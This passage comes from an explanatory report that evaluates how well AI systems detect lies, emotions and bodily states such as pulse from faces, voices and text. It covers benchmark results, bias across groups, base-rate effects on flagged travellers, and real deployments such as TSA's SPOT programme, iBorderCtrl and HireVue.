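The models did badly at naming the strategy. Bian and colleagues scored them by the average F1 across the six strategies. Random guessing would get about 15 out of 100. Without training on InfoCon, AffectGPT, a model specialised in emotion, had the best score, 24. Among general-purpose models, Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni (2025) also scored 24 and ByteDance's Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite (2026), a lightweight version, scored 21. On the simpler choice between consistent and inconsistent, Qwen3-Omni was right 59% of the time and Doubao 55%. Always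 answering "consistent" would have been right 56% of the time.

Training on 25,458 of the clips raised Qwen3-Omni's score from 24 to 39, and its accuracy on the simpler choice to 73%. But much of this improvement could come from learning to tell films from games. The clips come from 15 films and 151 games of Werewolf, and 77% of the film clips are consistent, compared with 31% of the game clips. Over the whole dataset, a rule that called every film clip consistent and every game clip inconsistent would be right 74% of the time. The researchers kept clips from the same film or game together when they divided the data, which stops a model from relying on recognising a particular film, but it could still use the difference between films and games.

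Some of the improvement seems to carry over to clips outside the training data. The trained Qwen3-Omni scored 62% on the Real-life Trial clips, compared with 53% before training. That is 11 more correct answers out of 121, so chance could explain part of the gain. The model also had access to the spoken words, so the gain may not come from facial expression or tone of voice.

Even after training, Qwen3-Omni recognised only 29% of the fabrications and none of the accidental slips. It became worse at spotting withheld information, although the training data had more examples of withholding than of several strategies it got better at recognising. This is consistent with the missing facts mattering more than the speaker's manner.

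Scripted films are also weak evidence about how liars behave, because actors recite both the honest and the dishonest lines from a script. A dishonest character may avoid people's eyes because the actor or director wanted the audience to notice. A model could learn these conventions and then look for them in real people, who don't follow them. The 18,237 clips also cover only 15 stories and their casts. As with MIDA, there is no human score to compare the models with, because the two people who checked 100 of the labels had the full background material.

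### Do words alone do better?

Most of the performance in these tests came from the words, so a system might do as well without the face and voice. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from 3,653 text-based classifiers across 25 years of research. The classifiers' average accuracy was 74.4%, adjusted to equal numbers of lies and truths.

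Most of these were classifiers trained on labelled lies, so the figure isn't comparable with the zero-shot results above. The type of model made little difference. Compared with simple statistical methods, fine-tuned language models of moderate size, such as BERT, were 3.5 percentage points more accurate, and large language models were 1.2 points less accurate. This partly reflects the difference between training a model and prompting it, since researchers had mostly just prompted the large models. The search for studies ended in March 2025, so the results don't cover later models.

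The average also overstates how well the classifiers detect deceit. Only 12% of the reports used statements whose truth could be verified, and only 24% of the classifiers were tested on a different dataset, where accuracy was about five points lower. A quarter of the reports used a collection of hotel reviews in which the genuine reviews came from travel websites and paid workers wrote the fakes. A classifier can do well on these by recognising where a text came from. Miah and colleagues' fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 scored 92% on the same reviews, but 58% on the MU3D transcripts.

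Loconte and colleagues conclude that accuracy has a ceiling of 70% to 75%, because methods in which people score statements by hand reach about the same level. The agreement is striking, but the figure is an average over easy and hard datasets, not an upper limit. The agreement also does not show that the remaining lies are undetectable, since the methods all rely on much the same information, the statement itself.

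### Would a better model help?

Facial expression and tone of voice are weak cues, so a model limited to them may have little room to improve. Nobody knows exactly how much, because researchers have measured only the cues they thought of. A model trained on enough varied recordings might find a combination of cues that nobody has looked for. To show this, it would have to score well on new people in a new setting.

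Models have more to gain from context. The earlier conversation helped GPT-4o mini far more than any description of a face did, and InfoCon's annotators needed the rest of the film to know what Becky was hiding. A model that can follow hours of talk, look up facts and ask questions could catch lies as successful interviewers do, like the detectives who knew that a suspect's village market had been cancelled. Catching that lie would show that the model reasons well about evidence, but wouldn't show whether it can read faces.

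The tests above don't show how well the strongest models of late 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2, would do with video. The newest OpenAI and Google models tested are from 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given only text. Within the tests, newer models were not consistently better. GPT-5 mini had a much lower binary accuracy on MIDA than GPT-4o mini, which was a year older, probably because it answered "neutral" more often. To separate skill from caution, researchers could ask each model for a probability rather than a verdict on whether a speaker is lying, and give human viewers the same clips with and without the words.

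## What can AI systems infer about emotion and bodily state?

Most emotion-recognition software has a more modest purpose than detecting lies, but developers can still make very different claims from the same video. If the corners of a woman's mouth rise during a job interview, the software's output might be that they rose, that she looks pleased, that she is pleased, or that she is faking pleasure to hide something. Each claim assumes more than the one before and is harder to check.

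| Inference | Ground truth | How well current systems do |
|---|---|---|
| A movement or sound occurred | Trained coders, or direct measurement | Well for large movements, poorly for some small ones |
| Observers would see or hear a certain emotion | Labels from several raters | Often 50% to 75% with several options, and about as well as one expert for a few emotions |
| The person feels that emotion | The person's own report | Close to chance in some tests, moderate in others |
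| The person has a hidden intention or is lying | Independent evidence | Usually 50% to 60% for lies told by new people in new settings |

Software can compute pitch directly from a clear recording, and trained coders can check a facial movement frame by frame. In *OpenFace 2.0* (2018), Baltrušaitis and colleagues reported that OpenFace's estimates had a correlation of 0.85 with coders' ratings for raised lip corners, but only 0.22 for stretched lips, which are part of the expression expected for fear.

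### What does a high score mean?

An emotion label can record what an actor was told to express, what observers thought they saw or heard, or what the person reported feeling. According to *The Emotion-Memory Link* (2025), developers use labels from hired observers more often than people's own reports. This is practical, since observers and software both have access only to outward behaviour. But even a system that predicts the observers' labels perfectly has only learned to predict the emotion they perceive, which may differ from what the person feels.

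*Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it matters whether a recording is labelled with the emotion the speaker was asked to express or the one listeners heard. The study used 6,902 recordings of Italian speakers acting out one of six emotions or a neutral state. Five listeners judged each recording. Their individual answers matched the requested emotion 66% of the time, and the most common answer for each recording matched it 79% of the time. All five listeners agreed on only 26% of the recordings.

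The best classifier identified the requested emotion in 82% of recordings by new speakers, averaged over the seven categories. A classifier trained to predict the listeners' most common answer scored 75%. Its accuracy was 92% when all five listeners had agreed, but 44% when only two of them had chosen the most common answer. Many of the errors in the second case are hardly errors, because the other three listeners hadn't chosen the answer counted as correct either.

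The classifier's 82% is higher than the 66% for individual listeners, but it had trained on thousands of these recordings and so had learned how people in this collection act angry or sad, rather than how real anger or sadness sounds.

Everyday conversation is harder to label. *Exposing Weaknesses in Emotion Recognition in Conversations* (2026) reports that annotators don't clearly agree on the emotion in many utterances from four widely used datasets. Researchers can count any label chosen by at least one annotator as correct, which is fairer to the model but makes the test easier. They can also have the model estimate how likely each emotion is and compare those estimates with the share of annotators who chose each one.

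### How do recent models score on faces and voices?

In *UEmo-D1*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose models on 41 sets of emotion questions in November 2026. They also trained a small model, also called UEmo-D1, on 977,270 labelled examples. The table gives accuracy on three kinds of test. Face tests used photographs and short videos, voice tests used mostly acted speech, and conversation tests combined picture, sound and words.

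| Model | Faces | Voices | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 51.5% | 53.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.6% | Not tested | 67.8% |
| UEmo-D1 before training | 34.5% | 47.0% | 64.7% |
| UEmo-D1 after training | 66.8% | 72.8% | 77.6% |
| UEmo-D1 trained without that kind of material | 30.2% | 45.3% | 67.5% |

When the researchers left the face datasets out of the training (last row), UEmo-D1 scored slightly worse on faces than it had before training, despite having seen hundreds of thousands of other emotion examples. Leaving out the voice datasets had the same effect on its voice scores. Much of its advantage over Gemini therefore probably comes from learning what particular datasets look like and how their annotators used the labels, so a company that filmed its customers under different conditions couldn't expect it to score 67%.

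UEmo-D1 also gives a probability for each emotion. On average, its confidence differed from its accuracy by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 13 or more for the other models whose confidence the researchers measured. This would help a user decide when to ignore an answer, if the confidence stays accurate on new material.

Scores from different tests can't show how much AI systems have improved. In *MME-Emotion*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 6,500 clips, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a recognition score of 39%. In *E³mo-Bench*, Gao, Jia and colleagues (2026) reported 62% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 58% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on emotions expressed in videos. But most of their questions were yes-or-no or multiple choice, and guessing would have scored 40%. GPT-5.4 also helped draft the labels, which may have favoured it, although people checked them.

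In both tests, the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models received the picture without the sound, so the results don't cover tone of voice. GPT-5.4 scored 70% with one video and did worse when comparing two. The best model on the comparisons scored 55%, where guessing would again be expected to score 40%. None of these tests included the strongest models of late 2026.

People disagree about faces too, so a fairer standard is how well one person agrees with another. Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, used 2,500 computer-generated portraits that four psychology experts had rated for 40 emotions. They measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Pairs of experts had an average kappa of 0.47 on the five emotions with the most agreement, such as amusement and anger, and 0.16 on the other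 35.

An earlier evaluation of the same portraits concluded that general-purpose models did little better than guessing. But its main prompt required each model to list exactly 25 emotions per face, so a model that recognised only three had to name 22 more. Hallmen and colleagues instead asked about each emotion separately ("Does this face express anger?") and used the probability the model gave to "yes". The average kappa for 11 open models was 0.55 on the five emotions with the highest agreement, and every model agreed with an individual expert more closely than a second expert did.

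This is strong evidence that models can match human impressions of some faces. However, only one model did better than the combined opinion of three experts, and the new method gave small and inconsistent gains on real photographs of posed expressions. The people in the portraits also don't exist, so neither the models' answers nor the experts' could be checked against what someone actually felt.

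### What happens when the words and the tone disagree?

A model that identifies emotion in speech may be relying on the words. Combei (2025), in *On the Contribution of Lexical Features to Speech Emotion Recognition*, found that models using only the words can perform as well as models that analyse the sound, and sometimes better. In *Pioneering Multimodal Emotion Recognition in the Era of Large Models* (2025), text alone and video alone each scored about 55%, while sound alone scored 47%.

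Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, used sentences whose words don't reveal the speaker's emotion, such as "It's eleven o'clock", spoken with different emotions. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 35% of the emotions from the sound, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. It scored 16% on laughs, sighs and other wordless sounds, where always giving the most common answer would have scored 33%. On sarcastic speech, it scored 37%, slightly below the 39% that the same strategy would have scored.

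How well a model identifies emotion in speech can depend heavily on the script. In *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, Jing and Laban (2026) tested a newer model, OpenAI's gpt-audio-1.5. On acted sentences written to express a particular emotion, it scored 81% to 85% from the transcript alone and up to 91% with the sound added. On lines from the television series *Friends*, it scored 60% or 61% from the transcript alone but 54% to 58% with the sound added.

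Jing and Laban also estimated how far the emotional tone of the words differed from that of the voice. Each standard deviation increase in this difference raised the odds of an error by 15% to 25% in all three of their datasets. Missing context probably contributes to the low scores on *Friends*, because the researchers tested each line without the conversation around it, and a word like "fine" can be cheerful or furious depending on what someone has just said.

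Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict*, used synthetic voices to create 378 utterances in which the tone deliberately conflicts with the words, such as an employee saying "I love it. Another spreadsheet" in a gloomy voice. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 35% on these, compared with 54% on *Friends* and 75% on a set of acted recordings. A model the researchers designed for such conflicts scored 59% on the 378 utterances. On another new dataset, without deliberate conflicts, that model scored 51% and Qwen2.5-Omni scored 71%, so the improvement on sarcasm did not make it better at recognizing emotion in general.

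### Can a system tell what someone feels?

The evidence is much weaker when researchers compare the software's output with people's own reports. In the user study *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (2026), people talked with a conversational agent and reported their emotions, most often happiness, calmness or attention. The facial software matched their reports 23.8% of the time, against 16.7% for guessing. In five of the eight cases where people reported attention, it classified their expression as disgust, perhaps because a concentrating face can look stern. The numbers are small, but the mistake would matter in a classroom or an interview, where people are supposed to concentrate.

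*I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026) found a similar gap when people worked with a robot. A model's descriptions of their emotions had an average semantic similarity of 0.86 to observers' descriptions in one study, and 0.69 to participants' own descriptions in another. Some of the difference may come from memory, because participants described their feelings only after the task.

In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained models on observers' ratings of emotion in podcast speech, then tested them on 273 monologues by people who had rated their own feelings immediately afterwards. They scored the models with a concordance correlation, which is 1 when predictions match the ratings exactly and 0 when there is no agreement.

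A model using the sound scored 0.48 at predicting observers' ratings of how calm or excited the speakers seemed, but only 0.03 at predicting how calm or excited the speakers said they felt. Models using the words scored about 0.3 at predicting how positive or negative the speakers said they felt. Human observers did little better, as their ratings had a concordance of 0.35 with the speakers' own for positive or negative feeling and none for excitement. A model trained to imitate such observers is unlikely to do much better than they do.

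The results improved when people talked about things that mattered to them. A language model reading the transcripts reached 0.8 for positive or negative feeling on the monologues judged most personally significant. The same model had selected those monologues, so the result needs repeating with independent judges. The speakers may also have said outright how they felt, and recognizing a stated feeling doesn't require interpreting tone of voice.

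Predicting a hidden intention takes more than inferring emotion or bodily state. Some benchmarks include "intent", but they mostly test humour, sarcasm and purposes such as praise or thanks. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 72% on such questions in tests by Wu and colleagues. Success at recognising sarcasm is poor evidence that a system can recognise lies, because sarcastic speakers, unlike liars, usually want the audience to notice what they are doing.

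### Can a camera measure a pulse?

Remote photoplethysmography estimates a person's pulse from ordinary video. Each heartbeat sends more blood into the small vessels of the face. Blood absorbs light, so the skin darkens, but too slightly for anyone to see. Software finds the skin in each frame, averages its colour, filters out slow changes and looks for the strongest regular rhythm. A rhythm of 1.2 cycles per second, for example, means a pulse of 1.2 × 60 = 72 beats per minute.

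An AI system's estimate of pulse can be checked more reliably than its estimate of emotion, because a sensor on the finger or chest can measure the pulse at the same time. Three teams competed to estimate pulse from video in the SVC 2026 challenge, which also tested lie detectors. Zhu and colleagues report that the best system had an average error of 3.2 beats per minute on videos from a dataset partly used in training. On videos of drivers from a dataset not used to train any of the systems, the smallest average error was 10.6 beats per minute, and the winner of the earlier round had an error of 17.8.

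The colour change is so small that movement and lighting can easily hide it. A head turn moves the skin into different light, talking shifts the cheeks and jaw, and a passing street lamp can brighten the whole face. *SkinMap* (2025) tries to reduce these problems by using visible skin all over the body and leaving out the mouth, eyes and hair. It reports that its method stayed accurate during talking and head rotation, while other methods failed. Any system that measures pulse during a conversation would need to handle both.

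Darker skin contains more melanin, which absorbs light before it reaches the blood and so weakens the pulse signal. *A Meta-Analysis of the Impact of Skin Type and Gender on Non-contact Photoplethysmography Measurements* (Nowara, McDuff and Veeraraghavan, 2020) combined three datasets with 73 people. Average performance fell significantly for the darkest skin type and slightly for women. The drop was larger for some methods than for others, so better algorithms can reduce the difference. SkinMap's developers report that it detects skin accurately across a diverse range of tones, but finding the skin in a picture is only the first step in measuring the pulse.

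Even a perfect measurement can't show why a person's pulse rose. A pulse of 95 could come from climbing stairs, coffee, a fever, medication, fear or excitement. Comparing it with the person's resting pulse doesn't separate these causes, so treating a traveller's fast pulse as a sign of guilt risks the Othello error.

### Drowsiness, pain and depression

Some narrower tasks are more promising because researchers can check the answer against something other than an observer's impression. To detect drowsiness in drivers, for example, a camera can measure how much of the time the eyelids are at least 80% closed. Researchers can compare this measurement with the driver's brain activity, reaction time or drifting out of the lane. The system doesn't have to infer what the driver feels or intends, because a driver whose eyes stay closed for two seconds is in danger whatever the reason.

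Researchers can control the cause of pain. For *Automatic Decoding of Facial Movements Reveals Deceptive Pain Expressions* (2014), Bartlett, Littlewort and colleagues filmed 25 people while they held an arm in ice water and while they faked pain with the arm in warm water. Observers could not tell real pain from faked pain before training, and they were right only 55% of the time after it. Software that measured facial movements was right 85% of the time, mainly because people faking pain opened their mouths too regularly.

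This is one of the better results for detecting any kind of deception from the face. But the study had only 25 participants, who were acting on request, and the pain of holding an arm in ice water is brief and uniform. A patient with years of back pain may show very little on the face, and software trained on ice-water pain could wrongly classify the patient as exaggerating.

Depression lasts for weeks, so it may affect a voice more consistently than a passing emotion does. *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool to Detect Signals Consistent With Moderate to Severe Depression* (Mazur, Costantino and colleagues, 2025) tested software from Kintsugi, a company that some of the researchers worked for. The software analysed at least 25 seconds of speech from each person. In a test group of 4,456 people, it flagged 71% of those with depression (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 74%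 of the others (its specificity).

The ground truth was a standard symptom questionnaire, not a doctor's diagnosis. Questionnaires have errors too, but this one covers sleep, appetite and mood over two weeks, which is more than an observer could learn from a short recording. At these error rates, the software might help identify who should be offered a proper assessment, but it could not replace one.

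### Are the errors the same for everyone?

The Kintsugi software's sensitivity was 74% for women and 59% for men, while its specificity was 69% for women and 84% for men. The two rates average about 71% for each sex, so the software separated depressed from healthy people about equally well in both groups. But it was more likely to flag women, so using a single threshold produced more false alarms among women and more missed cases among men.

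Race can affect the emotion that software attributes to a face. In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, Lauren Rhue (2018) tested two commercial systems, Face++ and Microsoft's Face API, on official photographs of 400 professional basketball players. Face++ rated Black players as angrier than white players even when they were smiling to the same degree. Microsoft's system rated Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous. Rhue didn't know what the players felt, but Black players had no obvious reason to be angrier in a team photograph. The results apply to the 2018 versions of these services.

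Human labels are one possible source of such differences. If raters tend to see anger in neutral Black faces, a model trained on their answers will learn to do the same. A test that uses the same raters' labels would count those biased answers as correct. Retesting with more photographs wouldn't reveal the problem unless researchers compared groups or used a different kind of label.

Software can mismeasure the facial movements of people with facial paralysis. Guarin, Yunusova and colleagues (2020), in *Toward an Automatic System for Computer-Aided Assessment in Facial Palsy*, found that software trained on healthy faces was less accurate at locating the eyes, mouth and other features in patients' photographs. Retraining it on patients reduced the error. But even software that measured movement perfectly could misjudge emotion, because someone who can raise only one corner of the mouth may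 be as happy as someone with a full smile. Many autistic people also express feelings in ways that others misread, so a system trained on typical observers' labels is likely to repeat those misreadings.

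## What happens when these detectors are used on real people?

Serious lies are much rarer among travellers at a border than in laboratory tests, which greatly changes what a positive result means.

Suppose that 1,000,000 people cross a border and 1,000 of them are lying about something serious. Suppose also that a detector correctly classifies 75% of the liars and 75% of the honest people, which is better than most detectors perform with new people in new settings.

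| | Flagged as lying | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liars | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Honest travellers | 249,750 | 749,250 | 999,000 |

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who are in fact lying:

PPV = 750 / (750 + 249,750) = 0.3%

If 1,000 of a million travellers were lying, a detector that was right 95% of the time would flag 950 liars and 49,950 honest travellers, so 1.9% of the people it flagged would be liars. It would have to be right 99.9% of the time before half of the people it flagged were liars.

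Now suppose half of the million people are lying, as might be true of suspects the police already have good reason to question. The detector with 75% accuracy flags 375,000 of the 500,000 liars and 125,000 of the 500,000 honest people, so its PPV is 75%.

In both settings, a flag from this detector multiplies the odds that someone is lying by 75/25, or 3. Among the suspects, the odds rise from 1:1 to 3:1. At the border, they rise from 1:999 to 3:999, so a flagged person is still almost certainly honest. A detector with 60% accuracy would multiply the odds by only 1.5.

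Testing the flagged travellers again would triple the odds a second time, to 9:999, but only if the errors in the two tests were unrelated. Someone who looks nervous in the first interview will probably look nervous in the next.

### Looking for nervous passengers at US airports

The largest attempt to find dangerous people by their behaviour relied on human observers. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began introducing its Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT) programme across the country in 2007. By 2012 the agency had spent about $900 million on it and had about 3,000 behaviour detection officers at 176 airports. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined the results in *Aviation Security* (2013).

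The officers learned 94 signs of stress, fear, deception and related conditions. They watched each passenger in the queue for less than 30 seconds and added up points for behaviour and appearance. Passengers who scored above a threshold had a pat-down, a bag search and a conversation with the officers, which took 13 minutes on average. The officers called the police if they found something such as a false passport or if the passenger gained enough further points.

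At 49 airports over two years, officers picked out about 61,000 passengers and referred 8,700 of them to the police, who arrested 365 (0.6% of those picked out). The recorded reasons for arrest included drugs, false documents, outstanding warrants and undeclared cash. TSA said that other agencies had looked into 50 to 60 referrals for possible links to terrorism, but that it rarely learned the outcome.

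A low arrest rate doesn't prove that SPOT failed, because arrests might have been even rarer among passengers chosen at random. The Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, commissioned a study to make that comparison. The study reported in 2011 that SPOT was 4 to 52 times better than random selection at finding high-risk passengers, depending on the definition of "high-risk." The definitions included carrying false documents or illegal items and being arrested.

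GAO found that the comparison was unfair. Passengers picked for their behaviour already had enough points to trigger a search, while randomly chosen passengers started with few or none. Both groups needed the same total before officers called the police, so passengers picked for their behaviour were more likely to meet a police officer and be arrested. The officers also knew how each passenger had been chosen, and might have searched the random group less carefully. At one airport, the selection wasn't truly random because officers called out whatever number came to mind.

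GAO also reanalysed 41 of the behavioural signs. It found that 18 were more common among high-risk passengers by at least one measure, but 20 were more common among passengers who were not high-risk. Some signs could be in both groups because there were several measures of risk. The underlying records were unreliable, so these results don't establish which signs work, but they also don't support adding up points for all of them.

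Officers seem to have applied the signs very differently. Some picked out 26 passengers per 160 hours of work, while at least 76 officers had no part in any referral for two years. Of 25 officers whom GAO interviewed, 5 said that colleagues at their airport chose passengers by race, national origin or appearance instead of behaviour. GAO did not verify these claims, but it cited a small 2010 study of a similar programme abroad that gives them some support. In that study, passengers picked for their behaviour were more likely to be sent for further questioning than randomly chosen passengers, but no more likely than passengers with similar physical characteristics.

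TSA later cut its list to 36 signs, including how a person swallows and how wide their eyes are open. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) checked all 178 sources that TSA cited for the new list and found that only 3 provided valid evidence for the signs they were meant to support. The other 175 included news articles, opinion pieces and screenshots of medical websites. TSA had no valid evidence for 28 of the 36 signs.

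Smithsonian magazine's *Why You Can't Spot a Liar Just by Looking* reports that the TSA stopped using dedicated behaviour detection officers but kept the method. Passengers made 2,251 formal complaints of profiling between 2015 and 2018. Complaints don't prove profiling, but vague behavioural signs make it hard for an officer to show that a search was done for another reason.

### Virtual border guards

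Software could apply the same rules to every traveller. The European Union spent €4.5 million on iBorderCtrl, a research project that combined document and identity checks with an automated lie detector. Before their journey, travellers would answer questions from an animated border guard on their own computer while the software analysed their faces through the webcam.

*Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing* (O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues, 2018) describes the developers' test of the lie detector. All 32 participants packed a suitcase and answered 13 questions presented with a still picture of a guard. Fifteen told the truth, while the other 17 had a false identity and a forbidden item in the case, such as soap powder standing in for drugs. For each second of video, the software summarised 38 features, such as whether the left eye was half closed, and a neural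 network scored that second from −1 (truthful) to +1 (deceptive). The software judged each answer by its average score.

The researchers trained the network on 30 people and tested it on the remaining two, one honest and one lying. They did this nine times with different pairs. Accuracy averaged 76% for honest participants and 74% for liars, but ranged from 10% to 100% for individuals. With only 18 individual results, the overall average has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. When the same people appeared in both the training and test data, accuracy rose to about 96%, presumably because the network had learned how those individuals behaved.

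Even the 75% accuracy may not come from detecting lies. Women made up 7 of the 17 liars but only 3 of the 15 truth tellers, so guessing that every woman lied and every man told the truth would have been right for 59% of the participants. Gender was one of the 38 inputs, according to *The politics of deceptive borders* (Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, 2019). Some of the liars had also watched a video about turning a disease sample into a weapon, which could have affected their facial expressions whether or not they lied.

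Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik used the developers' accuracy figures to calculate that if 5% of travellers lied, about 14% of those flagged would be liars. A flag would be more likely to be right than wrong only if more than about a quarter of all travellers were lying.

The project tested the system with border guards in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. In The Intercept's *We Tested Europe's New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019), a journalist describes trying it at the Serbian-Hungarian border. She answered 16 questions honestly, and the system judged four of her answers false. A Hungarian police officer said she should undergo further checks because of the result, but nobody carried them out. She saw her score only after making a formal request under data protection law.

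One case can't show how often the system was wrong, but this result is close to what you would expect from the developers' figures. If the system wrongly flags 24% of honest answers, an honest traveller who answers 16 questions will have about four flagged on average.

The pilot was voluntary, and Biometric Update's *EU to pilot AI facial analysis to catch dishonest travelers* reported that guards would not use the system's verdict to refuse anyone entry. It also reported that the project hoped to reach 85% accuracy. In the example of 1,000 liars in a million travellers, that would raise the share of flagged travellers who are lying (the PPV) to only about 0.6%. The EU's project summary on CORDIS, *Intelligent Portable Border Control System*, calls the results of some components promising but gives no accuracy for the lie detector on real travellers.

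Patrick Breyer, a German member of the European Parliament, sued to obtain the project's documents. According to ARTICLE 19's *EU*, the EU's research agency had given him one in full and another in part, but withheld many others to protect the companies' commercial interests. Debandt's *Breyer Case*, a law firm's account, reports that the EU's General Court partly annulled the refusal in December 2021 because the agency had not fully examined his request. Breyer appealed for wider access, but the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in September 2023. The court did reject the argument that the participants' existing duty to respect fundamental rights meant there was no overriding public interest in the documents.

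Patrick Breyer, a campaigner against the technology, says in *Breyer's lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research* that the released passages prove everyone involved knew that using the lie detector would be illegal and unethical. The European Commission's *Parliamentary question* (2020) describes iBorderCtrl as a completed research project that studied lie detection as one of several components. It is reasonable to research whether such a system works, but outsiders can't judge the answer while its details remain secret.

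AVATAR (Automated Virtual Agent for Truth Assessments in Real-Time) is an older system from the University of Arizona. Its developers tested it on the southern US border with applicants to a trusted-traveller scheme, and in 2012 they tried an early version with border guards from several EU countries. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik say that little is known about the outcome of these trials. A field trial can show that travellers are able to complete an interview with a machine, but it can measure accuracy only if the researchers know who lied.

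AVATAR's developers used mock crimes, with procedures meant to make participants anxious, and paid those who convinced a professional interviewer. O'Shea and colleagues note that avatar interviewers of this kind tend to measure arousal, through the voice or skin sweat, as a substitute for deception. In *Embodied Conversational Agent-Based Deception Detection* (2016), another mock-crime experiment, skin measurements confirmed that an avatar's questions aroused people, but an honest traveller who fears missing a flight may be aroused too.

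### Job interviews, benefits and insurance

HireVue, a US company that runs recorded job interviews for employers, used facial analysis to score applicants' suitability for a job rather than their honesty. Its software measured applicants' facial movements, voice and choice of words and compared them with those of people who had done well in similar jobs. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained about the system to the US Federal Trade Commission.

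HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing faces. It said software had become better at analysing language, and facial analysis no longer added much to its predictions. Kevin Parker, its chief executive at the time, said non-verbal data contributed about 0.25% of predictive power for most jobs and up to 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact, which wasn't worth the concern it caused. HireVue had a commercial reason to end the controversy, but it also had a reason to defend a feature it had sold for years, so its admission that facial analysis added little is fairly credible.

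Researchers are still trying to read honesty from applicants' faces, as in *Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying*. The base rate would be less of a problem here than at a border, because many applicants embellish. If 60% did and a detector were 75% accurate, about 82% of the applicants it flagged would have embellished, but so would a third of those it cleared. An employer who relied on it would also turn away a quarter of the honest applicants.

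Britain's Department for Work and Pensions tried Nemesysco's layered voice analysis on people claiming benefits. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik report that after three years and £2.4 million, the department concluded that the software was not useful.

Police forces can still buy NITV's voice stress analyser. Converus, a Utah company, sells police and employers a test called EyeDetect, which tracks a person's pupils and eye movements as they answer true-or-false statements on a screen. Pupil size is one of the better cues in the 2003 meta-analysis by DePaulo and colleagues, but its effect size of 0.39 would give only 58% accuracy by itself. EyeDetect also uses reading behaviour, so its accuracy could be higher.

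Clearspeed, another US company, sells insurers an automated telephone interview that uses the sound of a claimant's voice to rate the risk in their "yes" and "no" answers. Even when the result is called a risk level instead of a lie, most of the people flagged can be honest. If one claim in ten were fraudulent and the software were right 75% of the time, three out of four flagged claimants would be honest. The insurer could still save money by paying unflagged claims quickly, but flagged honest claimants would wait longer.

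### Is it enough to send people for further questions?

Defenders of these systems say that staff use a flag only to decide whom to look at more closely, not to condemn anyone. Homeland Security made this argument for SPOT, saying that officers looked for fear and stress and did not try to identify liars or terrorists directly. Doctors use screening tests this way, accepting many false alarms because a more accurate test follows and missing the disease would be worse.

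The argument is sound if the detector works and the follow-up is accurate. In the example of a million travellers, a detector with 75% accuracy would flag 250,500 people, including 750 liars. A random group of the same size would include about 250 liars, so the detector triples the number staff could catch. Checking everyone flagged, at 13 minutes each, would take about 54,000 hours. At 60% accuracy, the detector would flag 400,200 people, including 600 liars, compared with 400 in a random group of that size.

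Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much of a burden the follow-up is and what it can find. Searching a bag can reveal a weapon regardless of how its owner behaves. A second conversation about the traveller's plans is a weaker check, because the officer already knows about the flag and may take ordinary nervousness as confirmation. The burden may also fall repeatedly on the same people, such as a frequent traveller with facial paralysis who could be stopped on every trip.

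Another argument for using these detectors is that smugglers may stay away, or admit more, if they think a machine can expose them. The fall in lying at the Oklahoma jail is some evidence for this effect, known as the bogus pipeline. But a convincing fake would deter people just as well, so deterrence doesn't show that a detector is accurate. TSA could measure deterrence by randomly choosing which checkpoints use the programme and comparing what searches find at checkpoints with and without it.

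According to Smithsonian magazine, TSA also cites two cases in 11 years in which behaviour detection stopped three passengers from boarding with explosive or incendiary devices. Preventing even one bombing could justify a large expense, but the psychologist Samantha Mann replies that nobody can judge the programme without knowing how many attackers it missed. We would also need to know whether ordinary baggage checks would have found the devices anyway. GAO had already reported that TSA had data on the effectiveness of its checkpoint screening and explosives dogs, but none for behaviour detection.

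When GAO first criticised the programme, TSA answered that dozens of other countries, including Britain and Israel, used similar methods, according to The Fiscal Times. That would be useful evidence only if those countries had measured the results.

### How people use a machine's verdict

Most proposals leave the final decision to a person, who is supposed to catch the software's mistakes. Two experiments suggest that this is difficult. Both used written statements, so they show how people respond to the software's verdict, not how well software reads faces or voices.

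For *How humans impair automated deception detection performance* (2021), Bennett Kleinberg and Bruno Verschuere collected true and false statements from 1,640 people about their plans. Software alone classified 69% of the statements correctly. When human judges saw the software's classification and could overrule it, accuracy fell to about chance. When they could only adjust its score within limits, their changes did not improve accuracy or reduce it much. The judges tended to believe people, so they often overruled the software when it had correctly identified a lie.

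Alicia von Schenk and colleagues (2024), in *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, studied how software affects people's willingness to accuse someone. They trained a language model on true and false statements about weekend plans, and its predictions were correct about two-thirds of the time. Without its help, participants accused only 19% of the writers of lying, although half of the statements were lies. Participants who automatically received the model's prediction accused 13% of writers when it labeled the statement true and about 40% when it labeled the statement a lie.

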